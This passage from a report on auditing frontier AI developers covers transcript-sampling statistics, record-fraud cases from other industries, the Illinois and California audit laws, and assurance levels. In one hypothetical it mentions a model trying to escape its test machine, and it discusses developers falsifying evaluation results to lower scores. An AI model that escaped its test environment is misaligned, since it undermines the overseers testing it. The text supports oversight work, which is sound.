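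Interviews may be the only way to check whether staff tried hard to bring out the model's ability and whether anyone deliberately made the practice server harder to break into, because no calculation can show either. One engineer might lie convincingly, but several questioned separately would have to give matching accounts of what the server did, who noticed and what they wrote to each other about it.

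### How many transcripts to draw

If a share *p* of transcripts is false and the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of meeting at least one false transcript is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the transcripts in a file are false, an auditor needs about 300 random draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This figure assumes that the auditor could draw the same transcript twice. If the auditor sets each transcript aside after drawing it, a file of 1,200 requires only 264 draws.

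| False transcripts among 1,200 | Draws needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 6 (0.5%) | 471 |
| 12 (1%) | 264 |
| 24 (2%) | 140 |
| 60 (5%) | 57 |

The auditor can draw fewer records by considering the developer's motive. A developer that wants a low score has no reason to fake a success, so the auditor can sample only the listed failures. If someone changed 25 successes in run 142 to failures, the altered file would list 985 failures, and 110 draws from those would have a 95% chance of including an altered record. Sampling from the whole file would take 135 draws to reach the same chance.

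A Model Report under the European code may contain only five random samples from an evaluation. If 2% of the transcripts were alarming, perhaps because the model had tried to get out of its test machine, five samples would include at least one of them only 9.6% of the time. The AI Office can request more, and it should probably ask for a few hundred to have a good chance of seeing one.

The odds hold only if the auditor draws the sample. A developer with 12 false transcripts could hand over 264 of the other 1,188 and call them random, and nobody could tell otherwise from reading them. It could also draw several random samples and submit the most favorable one. The auditor should pick the transcript numbers after the developer has lodged the root, record the seed of the program that picked them so that others can repeat the draw, and ask for the transcripts the same day. The auditor should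 also draw from excluded and debugging runs.

An auditor may examine a false transcript without recognising it. If it recognises only half of the false transcripts it examines, it needs about 530 draws instead of 264 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 12. If it recognises one in five, even examining all 1,200 transcripts gives it only a 93% chance.

Reading is also slow. One person would need about five months to read 264 transcripts of 50,000 words each. A sensible auditor would have software recalculate the whole sample, then have people read the transcripts it flagged and about two dozen others.

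### False records in other industries

Drug laboratories have long kept automatic logs, called audit trails, of changes to their test data. In 2005 FDA inspectors found that chemists at Able Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, had turned failing results into passing ones by, among other things, changing recorded sample weights and swapping vials. The company's quality department had not reviewed the audit trails, which would have revealed the manipulation. Able recalled all its drugs and went bankrupt that year. An AI developer could make the same mistake by buying good logging software and never assigning anyone to review the logs.

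Dates can also reveal forgery. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug company, pleaded guilty to felony charges and agreed to pay $500 million to settle criminal and civil cases. Ranbaxy was supposed to test some drugs at intervals of several months to see whether they deteriorated in storage. It had done some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other and given the FDA false dates. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had exposed the company's practices.

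Auditors have falsified their own files too. In 2021 the US regulator of company auditors fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 over backdated papers. Deloitte's software stamped each sign-off with the time on the employee's computer, and some staff had changed the clock. A date from an AI developer's own machine is similarly weak evidence of when a test was run.

Britain's audit regulator fined KPMG £14.4 million in 2022 because some of the firm's staff had misled inspectors who were reviewing two of its audits. One was of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. During the inspection, the staff had created meeting minutes and passed them off as older documents. KPMG discovered this itself and reported it.

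The newest case involves Delve, a start-up that sold software to help companies pass security and privacy audits. In 2026 an anonymous article accused it of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms abroad. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes this and says the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates. Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has ended its relationship with the company. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports a class action against it. No court appears to have ruled on the accusations.

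The accusers claimed that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. This similarity is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems, because a legitimate template can contain a typing error. Matching test results for companies with different systems would be much stronger evidence. A language model could have written 494 different reports for very little money, so an auditor who looks only for copied text will miss reports fabricated that way.

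Insiders or leaks played a large part in the Ranbaxy, KPMG and Delve cases. These cases are a small and arbitrary selection, but they suggest that auditors should spend as much time on interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers as on checking hashes.

### Who may audit, and what they may see

The Illinois audit that begins in 2028 will be the first of its kind that American law requires. The auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks and reports, which also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor therefore has a good argument for testing whether a published score of 20% is true, not just whether the developer published a score.

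The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These materials include logs and probably weights, but the act does not expressly let the auditor question employees. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, developers may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developers' premises.

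Requiring the auditor to work on the developer's premises is reasonable, because the auditor can carry out all the technical checks there. Banning notes would do far more damage, because the auditor could not record which transcripts it drew or what was wrong with them. A good compromise would be to keep the notes in the developer's building, encrypted with the auditor's key, and let the auditor take away a hash of them. The developer then could not read or alter the notes, and its secrets would stay in the building.

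Critics doubt that anyone is ready to audit AI developers. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that their audit bill relied on "nonexistent infrastructure" and that auditors could not feasibly meet its demands. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, wrote that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls the objection weak because the audits do not start until 2028, which leaves time to prepare. It also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI, which will have to pay for audits, endorsed the bill.

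As critics say, nobody has yet settled the methods or certified the auditors. But an auditing profession is unlikely to develop before it has clients, and the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. The more realistic danger is that early auditors will confirm that documents exist without examining the transcripts.

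California passed two laws in September 2026 that should help. SB 813, in the version published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending one that misrepresents its findings or fails to keep adequate documentation. The framework is voluntary, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but a developer might still want an audit because the law makes one done under the state's standards relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

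The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about auditors. From January 1, 2029, only people and firms on a state register may sell audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. Nobody may work on an audit of something they were materially responsible for as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's independence rules instead.

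AB 1405 also makes the last step of the audit compulsory by requiring every report to list any material gaps in the evidence and any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess. In the invented case, the auditor would have to report a deleted checkpoint or a missing log even if the developer preferred to leave it out.

The first Illinois auditors will have little official guidance from California, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty starts and its register opens a year later. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a Virginia state commission is still studying how to license auditors and that legislators there could consider a bill in early 2027. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

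All these laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that finds too many problems may still lose the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and, for the most demanding audits, payment by someone other than the audited company.

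### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit cannot support the same conclusion as a three-year audit, so readers need to know which was done. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What it might catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an online interface; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safety measures | Any deliberate concealment |
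| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Careless practice; hand-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and records, and any relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; sabotage of the monitoring itself |
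| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as possible by the middle of the year with some investment. It described AAL-3 as possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

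An auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. AAL-2 is the closest match to the eight-step audit of checkpoint A because the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Detecting fraud reliably requires one of the two higher levels, which may not be ready when the Illinois duty begins. But once a developer has lodged its roots and kept its weights, recomputing hashes and recalculating a few hundred replies might take only days. Both checks can expose crude fabrication, so it would make sense to include them at AAL-2.

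Illinois does not specify an audit level. A developer could argue that a short review of its documents meets the requirement, although the act calls for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls. The maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit is about the same as the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A company that cared only about money might not be much deterred until a second violation, when the maximum triples.

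Auditors also need a rule for when a company refuses access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says they should draw an adverse inference unless the company has an adequate justification, and it cites financial auditing standards as precedents. Under those standards, an auditor that cannot get enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. For AI tests, declining to give an opinion is usually better, because a deleted log doesn't show that the score was false. A published report that reads "we could not form an opinion on the hacking test because the company had deleted the transcripts" would still embarrass a careless developer nearly as much as a finding of error.

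### The auditor's own papers

An auditor could do poor work or invent its findings, so someone may need to check the audit. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep their reports, and any documents needed to show the basis of their results, for at least ten years. American auditors of listed companies must keep theirs for seven years. After finalising a file, they cannot delete anything from it, and they must date and explain each addition.

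Illinois has no such rule for auditors, and its limits on copying can leave them without the evidence behind their own reports. Legislators evidently expected working papers to exist, because the act exempts them from public-records requests if they reach state officials. If one audit had to satisfy both states, California's rule might require the auditor to keep records for ten years that the developer had forbidden it to take off the premises. The encrypted archive on the developer's premises would ease this conflict if the contract guaranteed the auditor access for the full ten years.

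For checkpoint A, the auditor's file should contain at least the roots it received and who sent them, the seed and numbers of its random draw, the result for each transcript, the output of its re-runs, its interview notes and every request that the developer refused. The auditor should deposit a hash of this file with the regulator on the day it signs its report. If a dispute arises in 2035, the regulator can use the hash to check whether the auditor drew transcript 612 in April 2028 or added it to the file after signing the report.
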